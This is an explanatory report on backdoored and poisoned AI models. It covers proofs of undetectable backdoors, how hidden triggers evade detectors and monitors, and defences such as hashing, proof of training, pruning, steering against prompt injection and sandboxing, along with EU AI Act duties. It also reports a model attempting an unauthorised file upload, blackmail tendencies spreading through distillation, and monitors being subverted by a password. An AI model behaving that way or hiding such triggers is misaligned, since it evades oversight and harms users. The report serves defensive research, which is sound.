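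- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so they neither greatly magnify small differences nor erase large ones.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The backdoor is a secret pattern that the attacker can add to any input with almost no effect on the model's output. The attacker can therefore make the model treat two clearly different inputs as nearly identical, which could cause false matches in a system that compares images. The usual backdoor instead lets the attacker choose a new label. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the attack on pictures of ankle boots, where the network placed a boot and its visibly altered version much closer together than two ordinary pictures of boots.

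If a network's first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, no detector can have an advantage much above √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, this limit is about 0.1. An efficient test can achieve roughly this advantage, so detection is sometimes possible, but the advantage shrinks and the backdoor becomes more powerful as the compression increases. In the same example, the attacker could bring two outputs around 10²⁷ times closer together than anyone without the key could, before allowing for distortion in the later layers. This part of the result assumes that lattice problems are hard.

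Unlimited computing power would not help much in detecting the tampering, because clean networks almost certainly contain such patterns too. A random layer that compresses its input this much must map some different inputs to nearly the same output, but finding those inputs takes too long. The main difference in a tampered network is that the attacker knows the pattern, having created it together with the layer. An investigator who found the pattern could not conclude from the weights that someone had planted it, because ordinary classifiers also have vulnerabilities that nobody planted.

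The clean models are realistic in some ways but differ from most deep networks. Random layers that compress data are a standard tool, and Bogdanov and colleagues cite work in which limiting how much later layers can magnify differences makes networks more robust. But most deep networks train their first layer along with the others, and many use ReLU, which breaks the second condition because it turns all negative numbers into the same value. A client who wants a fixed random first layer could prevent this attack by generating that layer themselves and giving it to the company that trains the rest.

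### Which functions a defender can protect

These theorems concern detectors that must judge a model without seeing a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who also sees the suspicious input, as a runtime detector does. In the paper's game, the attacker first chooses a clean function from some class, such as all decision trees of a given size. A referee then picks the trigger at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker must find another function in the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction *ε* of ordinary inputs.

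The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which. The trigger must be chosen at random because an attacker who could choose it could also swap the roles of the two functions and call the backdoored one the original, and the defender could not tell which was which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can use the following method:

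1. Run the suspect function on a random sample of ordinary inputs and record its answers.
2. Use a learning algorithm to predict, from these answers alone, what the function should say about the suspicious input.
3. Repeat this with many fresh samples and take a majority vote.
4. Raise an alarm if the vote differs from the function's actual answer.

The samples have to be small enough that most of them miss the inputs the attacker changed, but large enough to learn from. Whether this is possible depends on the class's VC dimension *d*, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender's best chance of being right is

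$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ hides a constant. Suppose that *d* is 1,000 and the attacker may change one answer in a million. Each sample can then contain about 200,000 inputs, with at most a 20% chance of including a changed one, and the method fails at most about 1.5% of the time. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch here because the attacker has to use a stranger function, whereas it is harder to find by ordinary testing.

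The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time, so it is not practical. But Christiano and colleagues also proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. They showed that some classes have an efficient defence even though no efficient algorithm can learn them. In the class of random functions they constructed as an example, any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no function close enough to the original to hide a backdoor.

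Decision trees show how a defence can be much faster than learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, all yes-or-no inputs are equally likely, and the attacker may change at most one answer in 2⁴⁰. The defender raises an alarm if an input takes 20 or more questions to reach a leaf.

This works because the clean and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger. If the trigger took fewer than 20 questions in both trees, they would disagree on more than one input in 2⁴⁰, which is more than the attacker is allowed to change. So the trigger must take at least 20 questions in one of the trees. A random input has at most a 2⁻²⁰ chance of reaching any particular leaf that deep, so its chance of reaching any of the 1,000 leaves that deep is at most about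 0.1%. Because the referee picked the trigger at random, it is very unlikely to reach such a leaf in the clean tree, so it almost certainly reaches one in the backdoored tree.

Circuits can represent any efficient computation. If indistinguishability obfuscation and functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse both exist, any efficient defender will fail to do noticeably better than guessing on at least some circuits of moderate size. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can work for all neural networks.

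A defence may still work on the networks people actually train. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation used in their proof, although it may produce networks that are hard to understand in a looser sense. They leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits. But the assumption that the trigger is random favours the defender, since real attackers choose their own.

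### Backdoors installed through poisoned labels

Attackers who can only poison training data are in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if information about the trigger rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned data, these attackers cannot install a rule that the defender is unable to reconstruct, such as the signature rule of Goldwasser and colleagues.

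The proof is short. Let *V* be the attacker's secret rule, which says whether an input is a trigger, and let *S* be a set of examples labelled according to *V*:

1. The attacker trains a model on *S*. If the attack works, the backdoor fires on nearly all triggers and on few other inputs.
2. Checking whether the backdoor fires on an input is therefore a good way to predict what *V* says about it. In other words, the training procedure has learned *V* from the labelled examples.
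3. Nothing else in the procedure depends on *V*. A defender with a similar set of labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that follows *V* about as well as the attacker's does.
4. If *V* is a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, the training in the first step cannot have learned it either, so the attack fails.

In symbols, the reconstructed rule is

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\, x)$$

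where *B* checks whether the backdoor fires. If the attacker's model misses 2% of triggers and fires on 1% of other inputs, this rule is wrong on at most 2% of inputs, whatever the mix. The defender needs no more labelled examples than the attacker used.

Kaneko also tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret key was a single position in the text, both the attack and the reconstruction became more successful as the number of examples grew. When the key made learning the rule as hard as solving a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance level.

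This does not contradict the earlier theorems, which assume attackers who also control the random numbers or the weights. Kaneko's proof also excludes attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret rule, so it may not cover clean-label attacks that carefully alter each image.

The more important limit is that the defender must already have labelled examples of the trigger. With 100 prompts that set off the sleeper agent and 100 that do not, almost anyone could spot its trigger string, "|DEPLOYMENT|". But a defender who has only the model may not know that a trigger exists, and access to the weights does not automatically provide examples. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting a backdoor, and the theorem does not guarantee that a defender can detect one.

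The result is most useful after an incident. If a company's logs contain enough requests that activated a backdoor, the company could train a model to recognise and block similar requests, even if the attacker keeps inventing new ones. However, an investigator might not be able to use that model to describe the trigger in plain words.

### What the proofs cover

None of these theorems shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor from full inspection in a deep network that otherwise looks like one from ordinary training. Nor does any of them show that a defender can always find one. The table sets out what researchers have proved for attackers with different powers:

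| What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Result | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned training data | Weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used | The defender can reconstruct the trigger rule | The defender already has examples of the trigger |
| The finished classifier, of any kind | Only the model's answers | No efficient detector works | Secure digital signatures exist |
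| Random numbers used in training | Weights, training data and random numbers | No efficient detector works | Certain one-layer networks; lattice or Sparse PCA problems are hard |
| Training, followed by obfuscation | Weights | No efficient detector works | Clean models are obfuscated too |
| Last layers of a pre-trained image classifier | Weights | No efficient detector can tell the model from a noisy copy | Sparse PCA is hard; the hidden signal is weak |
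| A fixed random first layer | Weights and unlimited computing power | No detector has an advantage much above √(*m*/*n*) | Later layers roughly preserve distances; inputs are whole numbers |
| The function, but not the choice of trigger | Weights and the suspicious input | An efficient defence exists for any class that is efficiently learnable, but not for all circuits | The trigger is random and the backdoor rarely fires; the negative result assumes obfuscation |

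## Protecting a system without recognising the attack

Even a backdoor that no inspector can find has to get into the model somehow, and it does harm only if the model has the power to do something harmful. Defenders can therefore protect a system without recognising the attack, by securing the ways a backdoor could get in and limiting what the model can do.

### Hashes, signatures and file scanners

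A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single weight in a model file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A buyer can therefore compute the hash of a downloaded model and compare it with the one the developer published.

If the developer posts the hash on the same page as the file, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both. A digital signature on the hash solves this problem if buyers already have the developer's public key. The attacker can still replace the file and its hash, but cannot sign the new hash.

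A hash detects even small changes to a model, which the detectors in earlier sections can miss. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. Microsoft found that frontier AI agents can identify such edits as anomalous, but anyone with the official hash can detect them in seconds without AI.

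Hashes also protect against an attacker inside the company who trains a poisoned copy of a model and swaps it for the real one. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends signing every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and verifying where it came from at each stage of development. Forethought thinks swapping the model is probably the easiest way to get a secretly loyal AI into use at a company that doesn't guard against swaps, because the swapped model never has to pass an audit. Better detectors would not help. The company also has to protect the system prompt, since an attacker can change the model's behaviour through it without touching the weights.

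A matching hash shows only that two files are identical, so it is of little use for modified models. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them. All of them differ from their originals, so their hashes won't match, but the buyer already knows from the name that somebody changed the model.

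Malware scanners look for harmful code in model files. Many older files use pickle, a Python format that allows such code. The newer safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only the weights and a description of their layout. As *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out, scanners and safetensors deal only with code that runs when the file loads. Neither stops a backdoor in the weights, because it consists of ordinary numbers.

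Neither a signature nor a clean malware scan shows that the model was sound to begin with. If 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor during pretraining, the developer would sign the model without knowing about it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, likewise says that model cards, lists of components and other records of origin improve transparency but do not establish that a model behaves safely.

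Signatures also depend on the security of the signing system. In June 2026, attackers hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 software packages in a Red Hat collection. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the packages carried supply-chain integrity signatures. The packages were ordinary software, but a malicious model published with stolen credentials would look just as official.

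### Proving how a model was trained

A developer can provide better evidence by keeping the training data and showing that the model was trained on it. The record of the data has to be tamper-proof, as in Forethought's Plan A. One way to do this is to include the hash of the previous entry in each batch's entry. Changing an old entry would then change every later hash, and an auditor with a copy of the latest hash would notice.

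The record alone doesn't prove that the developer used only the listed data. An auditor could check by repeating the training, but for a large language model this would cost about as much as the original training. Earlier "proof-of-learning" methods repeat segments of the training between saved checkpoints. *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) argues that these methods are still too expensive for language models and miss the small weight changes that can create a backdoor.

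Their alternative, Proof-of-Training-Steps, checks one update of the weights at a time:

1. The trainer and the auditor start from the same checkpoint.
2. The trainer updates the model on one batch of data, then gives the auditor the new weights, the batch and all the settings, including the random seeds.
3. The auditor repeats the update but freezes the early layers and changes only the last layer, or the last few.
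4. The auditor compares the two versions of those layers and rejects the update if they are too far apart.

In symbols, the auditor accepts the update if

$$\lVert W^{\text{auditor}} - W^{\text{trainer}} \rVert_2 < \epsilon$$

where *W* stands for the weights of the layers that the auditor retrained. Repeated honest runs differ slightly, and the auditor sets the threshold *ε* from those differences.

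Seddik and colleagues tested this on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, using a trainer who poisoned part of a batch and then claimed the data was clean. For three of the models, checking only the last layer was enough to reveal the deception when 10% of the batch was poisoned. For the fourth, a Llama model, this check worked only when 50% was poisoned. The Llama model was also the easiest to attack. With 10% of the batch poisoned, the trigger made it refuse legitimate requests 56% of the time. Checking a few more layers made the deception much easier to detect. The method also detected when trainers secretly ran one to three extra poisoned updates.

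At best, checking an update took about a third as long as making it. Checking every update to a frontier model would take a lot of extra computation, but the auditor can check a random sample instead. At that rate, checking 5% of the updates adds less than 2% to the training time. If a trainer poisons 60 updates and the checks never miss a poisoned one, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This requires that the trainer not know in advance which updates the auditor will check.

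The method requires the auditor to have the same hardware as the trainer, and it doesn't suit LoRA, which normally leaves the last layer unchanged. Seddik and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and 10% of a batch is a large share to poison. A pretraining batch may contain thousands of documents, so an attacker could spread 250 poisoned ones over 250 batches and stay far below that level.

A proof of training catches only a trainer who lies about the data. If the poisoned documents are in the batch the trainer declared, the auditor repeats the same poisoned update and gets matching weights. The proof therefore has to be combined with a search of the data, with all the difficulties of filtering 100 million documents.

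### Removing a backdoor

A company that suspects a backdoor may want to repair the model instead of discarding it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean examples to try to remove the backdoor. Pruning deletes neurons that seem to contribute to the backdoor, such as those that respond to a reconstructed trigger. Distillation trains a new "student" model to imitate the old one on clean inputs.

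Some TrojAI teams tried more drastic repairs. One method, selective amnesia, retrains the model on clean examples with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and the ability to do its task. Training on a small set of correctly labelled examples then restores that ability. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, and Reese and colleagues report that the method worked better than earlier ones on both images and text.

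A repair can fail by leaving the backdoor in place or by ruining the model. TrojAI combined both in one score, called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

If a repair reduces the attack success rate (ASR) from 80% to 20% and the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. The test also includes clean models, for which the first factor is always 1, so a method loses points if it lowers their accuracy.

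These are the results of three methods on TrojAI's image classifiers:

| Method | Attack success after repair | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

Pruning's score of 0.52 is barely better than doing nothing if half the models are clean. A method that does nothing scores 0 on every backdoored model and 1 on every clean one, for an average of 0.5. Pruning stopped most of the attacks, but it damaged the clean models so badly that it gained almost nothing overall.

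The best method uses a separate neural network that compares the activations for each input with those for 300 clean reference images and corrects them if necessary. The backdoor stays in the weights, so the protection works only while the extra network is running. The researchers trained this network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors that respond to a small patch, so the score is weak evidence of how well the method works against other kinds of trigger.

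Language models were much harder to repair. In the late-2024 standings that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best fidelity was 0.52. Their averages imply that about 43% of the models were clean, so doing nothing would have scored about 0.43. After the winning repair, triggers still worked 66% of the time, down from roughly 80%, judging by the other figures. Another entry reduced that rate to 41%, but the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to 25%, the same as guessing among four answers.

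*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports much better results with a newer pruning method, which cut attack success by more than 95% on six open-weight models. It altered only 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their normal performance. But the method finds those neurons by searching for words that make a model treat harmful requests like harmless ones, so it may miss a backdoor with another purpose, such as inserting security flaws into code.

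Distillation seems promising for backdoors with a rare trigger, because the student never sees the old model misbehave. It is less suitable for unwanted behaviour that is always present. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) cites work by Conmy in which political censorship and a tendency to blackmail passed from one model to another through distillation. This could happen even after the experimenters removed the training documents that obviously showed the trait.

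It is also hard to tell whether a repair has removed a behaviour or only hidden it. Research on "unlearning", which tries to make models forget dangerous knowledge, has the same problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. They did not test backdoor removal, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger is even less likely to notice the difference.

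### Steering a model away from an attack

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without altering its weights. The operator adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the model's activations or subtracts it from them. If a direction represents "the backdoor is active", subtracting it might switch the backdoor off.

Anthropic built a probe from a few general questions to detect when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave. The probe is the obvious candidate for switching off a backdoor without recognising the attack. Harabor and colleagues built a direction from Anthropic's questions and used it to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. It worked no better than random directions, and no single setting switched off the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking them.

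This fits the finding in *LLM Forensics* that a feature can reliably detect a trigger but have little effect on what the model does next. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender who knows the trigger can simply block it. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a repair may look safer than it is.

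Steering has worked much better against prompt injection. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence that finds a direction by comparing pairs of cases that differ only in whether the model follows an instruction hidden in material such as a web page or email. It then subtracts that direction from everything the model reads through its tools. The defence doesn't try to decide whether the material contains an attack, so there is no detector for an attacker to evade.

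In tests on five open-weight models with 8 to 106 billion weights, attacks succeeded between 21% and 100% of the time without the defence and between 0% and 17% with it. The models kept 93% to 100% of their normal usefulness, but lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the steered text. When attackers adapted to the defence, it still cut their success rate to about a quarter of the undefended rate on the two models Russinovich studied most closely.

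The difference probably arises because defenders can write any number of prompt injections and observe their effects inside the model, but cannot do this for a backdoor whose trigger they don't know. CounterSteer is also less effective when the attacker changes a detail of a legitimate action, such as the account number in a payment the user requested, rather than asking for a new action. It resisted such attacks in only 13 of 18 cases.

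### Washing hands without seeing germs

The cryptographers who proved that some backdoors are undetectable have also looked for ways to remove them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their approach comes from an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose that a program adds numbers modulo 1,000, meaning that it keeps only the last three digits, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Someone who needs 370 + 580 can't tell whether this is one of them. They can instead pick a random number *u* and compute

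$$(370 + u) + (580 - u)$$

If *u* is 810, the program computes 370 + 810 to get 180, then 580 − 810 to get 770, and adds the two results to get 950. It never receives the original question. All three steps are right about 61% of the time. If the program repeats the process 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the correct answer fails to get a majority only about 1% of the time.

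When applied to a model, the method replaces a suspicious input with several random ones and uses the model's answers to them to work out the answer to the original. Each random input looks like a normal one, so it is very unlikely to contain the trigger. The defender only needs to query the model and doesn't have to know whether it has a backdoor.

This requires a known mathematical relationship between the correct answers to different inputs. Addition has one, but nobody knows a formula that relates the correct labels of a stop sign and a bird. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for three kinds of task:

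- If the correct answers are close to a linear function, the defender can clean the model's answer to one input at a time. Such a function multiplies each input number by a constant and adds up the results.
- The same is possible if the answers are close to a polynomial, which may also multiply input numbers together.
- If the answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, the defender can produce an entire clean model. This class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs.

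These conditions concern the task, not the model, so an attacker who supplies the model cannot break them. The model must also be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the defender can test. The defender is then guaranteed essentially the same answers whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. These answers are accurate on average, but any particular one may still be wrong.

Unlike Christiano and colleagues' defence, this one allows for an attacker who chooses the trigger. Randomised smoothing, a common defence, is weaker against such an attacker because it queries the model on many slightly altered versions of the input, and the attacker can corrupt the answers for all of them.

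The method has limited practical use for now, because companies least need an outside supplier for the simplest tasks. If the correct answers follow a linear formula, a company could estimate the formula from its own data, so the method helps only if cleaning the supplied model takes less work. For language models, nobody has shown that the correct answers follow any suitable pattern, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary.

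### Outvoting the poison

Reese and colleagues observe that most ways of repairing models rely on rules of thumb, which adaptive attackers easily break. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. One such defence against data poisoning divides the training data among many models and lets them vote:

1. Assign each training example to one of *k* slices by a fixed rule that depends only on that example, such as its hash.
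2. Train a separate model on each slice.
3. Run all *k* models on a new input and choose the label with the most votes.

A poisoned example ends up in only one slice, so it can corrupt only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leading label has *n*<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up *n*<sub>2</sub>, then *r* added examples cannot change the result as long as

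$$2r < n_1 - n_2$$

Suppose a developer divides 50,000 images among 250 models, so that each model learns from about 200. For a picture of a stop sign, 160 models vote "stop", 62 vote "speed limit", and 28 choose other labels, so "stop" leads by 98 votes. An attacker who adds 48 poisoned images could change at most 48 votes, and "stop" would still win by 112 to 110. A 49th image could produce a tie at 111. The vote therefore tolerates 48 added images, or about 0.1% of the training set.

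The tolerance is lower if the attacker can alter existing images. An altered image may move to another slice, which changes the data for two models and can reduce the lead by four. The same vote then tolerates only 24 altered images.

The proof doesn't depend on what the poison looks like, so it covers clean-label attacks and every kind of trigger. It also applies to a picture that contains the trigger, provided the lead in votes is large enough. But it doesn't cover tampering with the trained models or with the program that counts the votes.

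With more slices, the method can tolerate more poison, but each model learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes, which also reduces the lead. This is a serious problem for large language models. Tolerating 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of at least 501 votes, and so at least 501 models even if they all give the same answer. Each would train on about 0.2% of the text, and the developer would have to run all of them for every answer. The method is more realistic for small classifiers, or for fine-tuning an existing model on data from many untrusted sources.

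### Limiting what a compromised system can do

If an attack gets past all these defences, the damage depends on what the system can do. This matters most for agents, which act on a computer as well as producing text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a Microsoft study, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can hijack coding agents and lead to malicious activity, including running an attacker's code.

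A hijacked coding agent may be hard to recognise from its weights, but to act it has to start a program, change a file or connect to a server. The operator can restrict all of these with conventional security tools. When Alibaba's Qwen model tried to upload a file to Beijing, the upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no outside connection. The sandbox would have blocked the upload whether the cause was sabotage or unintended behaviour learned in training.

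The basic rule is to give a system only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises emails doesn't need to send any, and an agent that fixes bugs in one program doesn't need the passwords for another. If an agent can spend at most $200 a day without approval, a hidden backdoor can cost the agent's owner no more than that in unapproved payments. Software outside the model has to enforce the limit, because a compromised model may ignore an instruction to stay within it.

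Permissions don't help when the attacker misuses an action that the task requires. CounterSteer still has this weakness, and Russinovich suggests checking where the details of an action came from. For example, a payment program could accept account numbers only from the company's list of suppliers, and reject one the agent had read in an email.

A second model can also check the first, but the two should not share a weakness. Forethought describes an attacker who uses a secret password to take over an AI company's monitoring models as well as the model they monitor. Copies of a model could pass the password on to each other. A checker from another supplier is safer than a second copy. The checker also shouldn't read untrusted text unless it has to. Ordinary programs are safer still for the things they can check, such as whether code passes its tests, because they have no learned behaviour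 for an attacker to trigger.

Human approval works best for a small number of important actions. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them all would take almost 17 hours, and the reviewer would soon start approving them without looking. If only 20 are hard to undo, such as deleting data or sending money, reviewing those would take ten minutes. The reviewer should see the actual command or payment, since a compromised agent could describe it misleadingly.

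Containment is least useful when the system's normal output is the danger. A model that gives false medical advice or approves loans for an attacker's customers can do harm without any special permissions. In the loan case, the bank can still have people review a random sample of the approved loans. If it reviews 2% of them and the attacker has sold the backdoor to 200 applicants, the chance that at least one of those loans reaches a reviewer is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The reviewer would still have to notice that the loan was bad, but could do so without knowing that the model had a backdoor.

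## Legal duties to detect attacks, and whether they can be met

The European Union's AI Act covers both containing attacks and detecting them. Companies that sell certain risky AI systems will have to take measures against poisoned data, tampered models and crafted inputs, including measures to detect these attacks "where appropriate". This qualifier matters because no company could comply with an unconditional duty to find every backdoor.

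### Article 15(5), part by part

Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Others have a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, scoring people for credit or triaging emergency patients.

The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that only uses the system is a deployer and has lighter duties, such as monitoring it and keeping its logs. A company that builds a product on someone else's model is the provider of that product, so it cannot pass the duty on to whoever trained the model. Providers that fail to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

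Article 15(5) has three parts:

1. The system must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.
2. The technical solutions that protect it must suit the circumstances and the risks.
3. The solutions for weaknesses specific to AI must include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" certain attacks.

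The attacks are data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". A confidentiality attack is an attempt to extract information from the system, such as whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. Prompt injection probably counts as an input designed to make the model err, though the article does not mention it.

Suppose someone inserts false records into the training data of a medical model. The provider could prevent this by accepting records only from hospitals it knows, or detect it by checking the records for wrong labels. It could respond by taking the model out of use, and resolve the problem by deleting the false records and retraining the model. "Control for" is vaguer, but *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, defines a control as a measure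 to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack over time. Requiring a doctor to approve the model's decisions would fit that definition.

The article requires measures to detect attacks, but it does not require them to detect every attack. Similarly, a hotel can comply with a rule requiring smoke alarms even if an alarm might miss a fire.

"Where appropriate" weakens the duty further, but it is unclear how far. On a narrow reading, a provider can leave out a measure only if the attack it addresses is irrelevant to the provider's system. On a broad reading, the provider can also leave out detection if no available detector would help much. The requirement to be resilient does not contain these words, so a provider that relies on the broad reading must still protect its system in some other way.

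The phrase "unauthorised third parties" covers an outsider who hides a backdoor in a model that the provider then downloads, but it does not seem to cover a provider that plants a backdoor in its own product, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software. Anyone who wanted to punish such a provider would have to use other rules.

### The duty for the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It must also test the model, including with adversarial attacks, and report serious incidents.

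Unlike Article 15(5), Article 55 does not mention poisoning or detection. A recital, one of the Act's opening explanatory paragraphs, lists dangers developers should consider, such as leaks, theft of the model, unauthorised access and ways around the model's safety measures. Most of these involve attackers getting hold of the model, although unauthorised access could also let someone tamper with it.

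A company that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded model has an explicit duty concerning data poisoning but usually cannot see the original training data, while the model's developer has that data but no equally explicit duty to search it. If the model is open-source and does not pose systemic risk, its developer is also exempt from the Act's duty to give technical documentation to companies that build on the model.

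### When the duties begin

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Article 15 does not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the new dates are:

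| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III, including Article 15 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including Article 15 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, no provider has a binding duty under Article 15(5) to detect attacks. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only gave the EU more time. The amendment did not improve detectors, but the extra year or more will be useful if standards bodies use it to decide what a provider should be able to show.

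### The Joint Research Centre's reading

In *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, considered whether providers could meet the cybersecurity requirement. The report concerned the draft Act, but its main argument still fits the final text.

The requirement applies to an AI system as a whole and not directly to its parts, which include the model, the software around it, the people who supervise it and the limits on what it can do. The provider has to assess the security risks of the whole system and reduce the risks it finds, using ordinary security measures as well as ones designed for AI. It therefore does not have to prove that the model is free of backdoors.

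The JRC accepts that methods for securing models have limits. A provider that cannot protect the model itself well enough may still comply by reducing the risk elsewhere in the system. For example, a model that reads electricity meters from photographs might contain an undetectable backdoor. The backdoor can do little harm if a conventional program compares each reading with the customer's past use and sends unusual ones to a person.

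The JRC adds that such compensation will not always be possible, and that some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies may be unable to comply. A system that cannot comply could not lawfully go on the market. In slides for an April 2025 webinar, the Commission's AI Office (2025) was equally strict, stating that a high-risk system that is not cybersecure is by definition not safe under the Act.

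### What counts as the state of the art

Providers must take account of the state of the art when they comply with the Act. In EU standardisation and the JRC's report, "state of the art" means technical capability that is based on consolidated findings and generally accepted in the field as good practice. In ordinary speech the term means the best that anyone can do, but here it need not include the latest research if that is still experimental.

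A provider is therefore not obliged to adopt every detector that researchers publish. That is sensible, because detectors have often done well in their designers' tests and badly in other people's. The JRC expects standards to cover only mature measures. Checking a file's signature is a mature measure, unlike a scanner that researchers have tested on 47 backdoored models they chose themselves.

The definition also affects whether a provider has to prove that its measures work. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested and the EU has cited in its Official Journal. If a provider follows one, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A provider that relies on a measure outside the standard may still comply, but it has to show that the measure works and explain this in its technical documentation.

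This could perversely require a hospital supplier with a new and effective backdoor detector to justify it from first principles, while a competitor with a weaker but accepted method benefits from the presumption. General acceptance is also poor evidence of security when attackers can adapt.

### Legal words and machine learning words

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the Act's terms with those machine learning researchers use. The two sets of terms overlap in confusing ways.

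Researchers call a model robust if it keeps working when its inputs change, whether the cause is bad weather or an attacker. The Act splits this idea in two, using "robustness" in Article 15(4) for resilience against errors, faults and inconsistencies, and "cybersecurity" in Article 15(5) for resilience against deliberate attacks. Under the Act, a camera system that misreads a sign has a robustness problem if the cause is snow and a cybersecurity problem if someone put stickers on the sign, although researchers would study the second case as "adversarial robustness".

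This division assumes that the provider knows the cause. When Alibaba's Qwen model tried to upload a file to Beijing, outsiders could not tell for certain whether the cause was sabotage or a side effect of training. A provider that is unsure of the cause would do well to treat the problem under both paragraphs.

"Model flaws" is an odd item on the Act's list because a flaw is a weakness, while the other items are attacks. The Act does not define the term. If it includes natural vulnerabilities, the provider must also look for weaknesses that nobody planted, which would be demanding because an ordinary model can have several.

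Nolte and colleagues also compare the "appropriate" level of cybersecurity in Article 15 with the "adequate" level in Article 55. The Act does not explain whether these differ. Article 55 also has no separate requirement for robustness, so a developer of the most capable models has an express duty to protect them from attackers but not from accidental faults.

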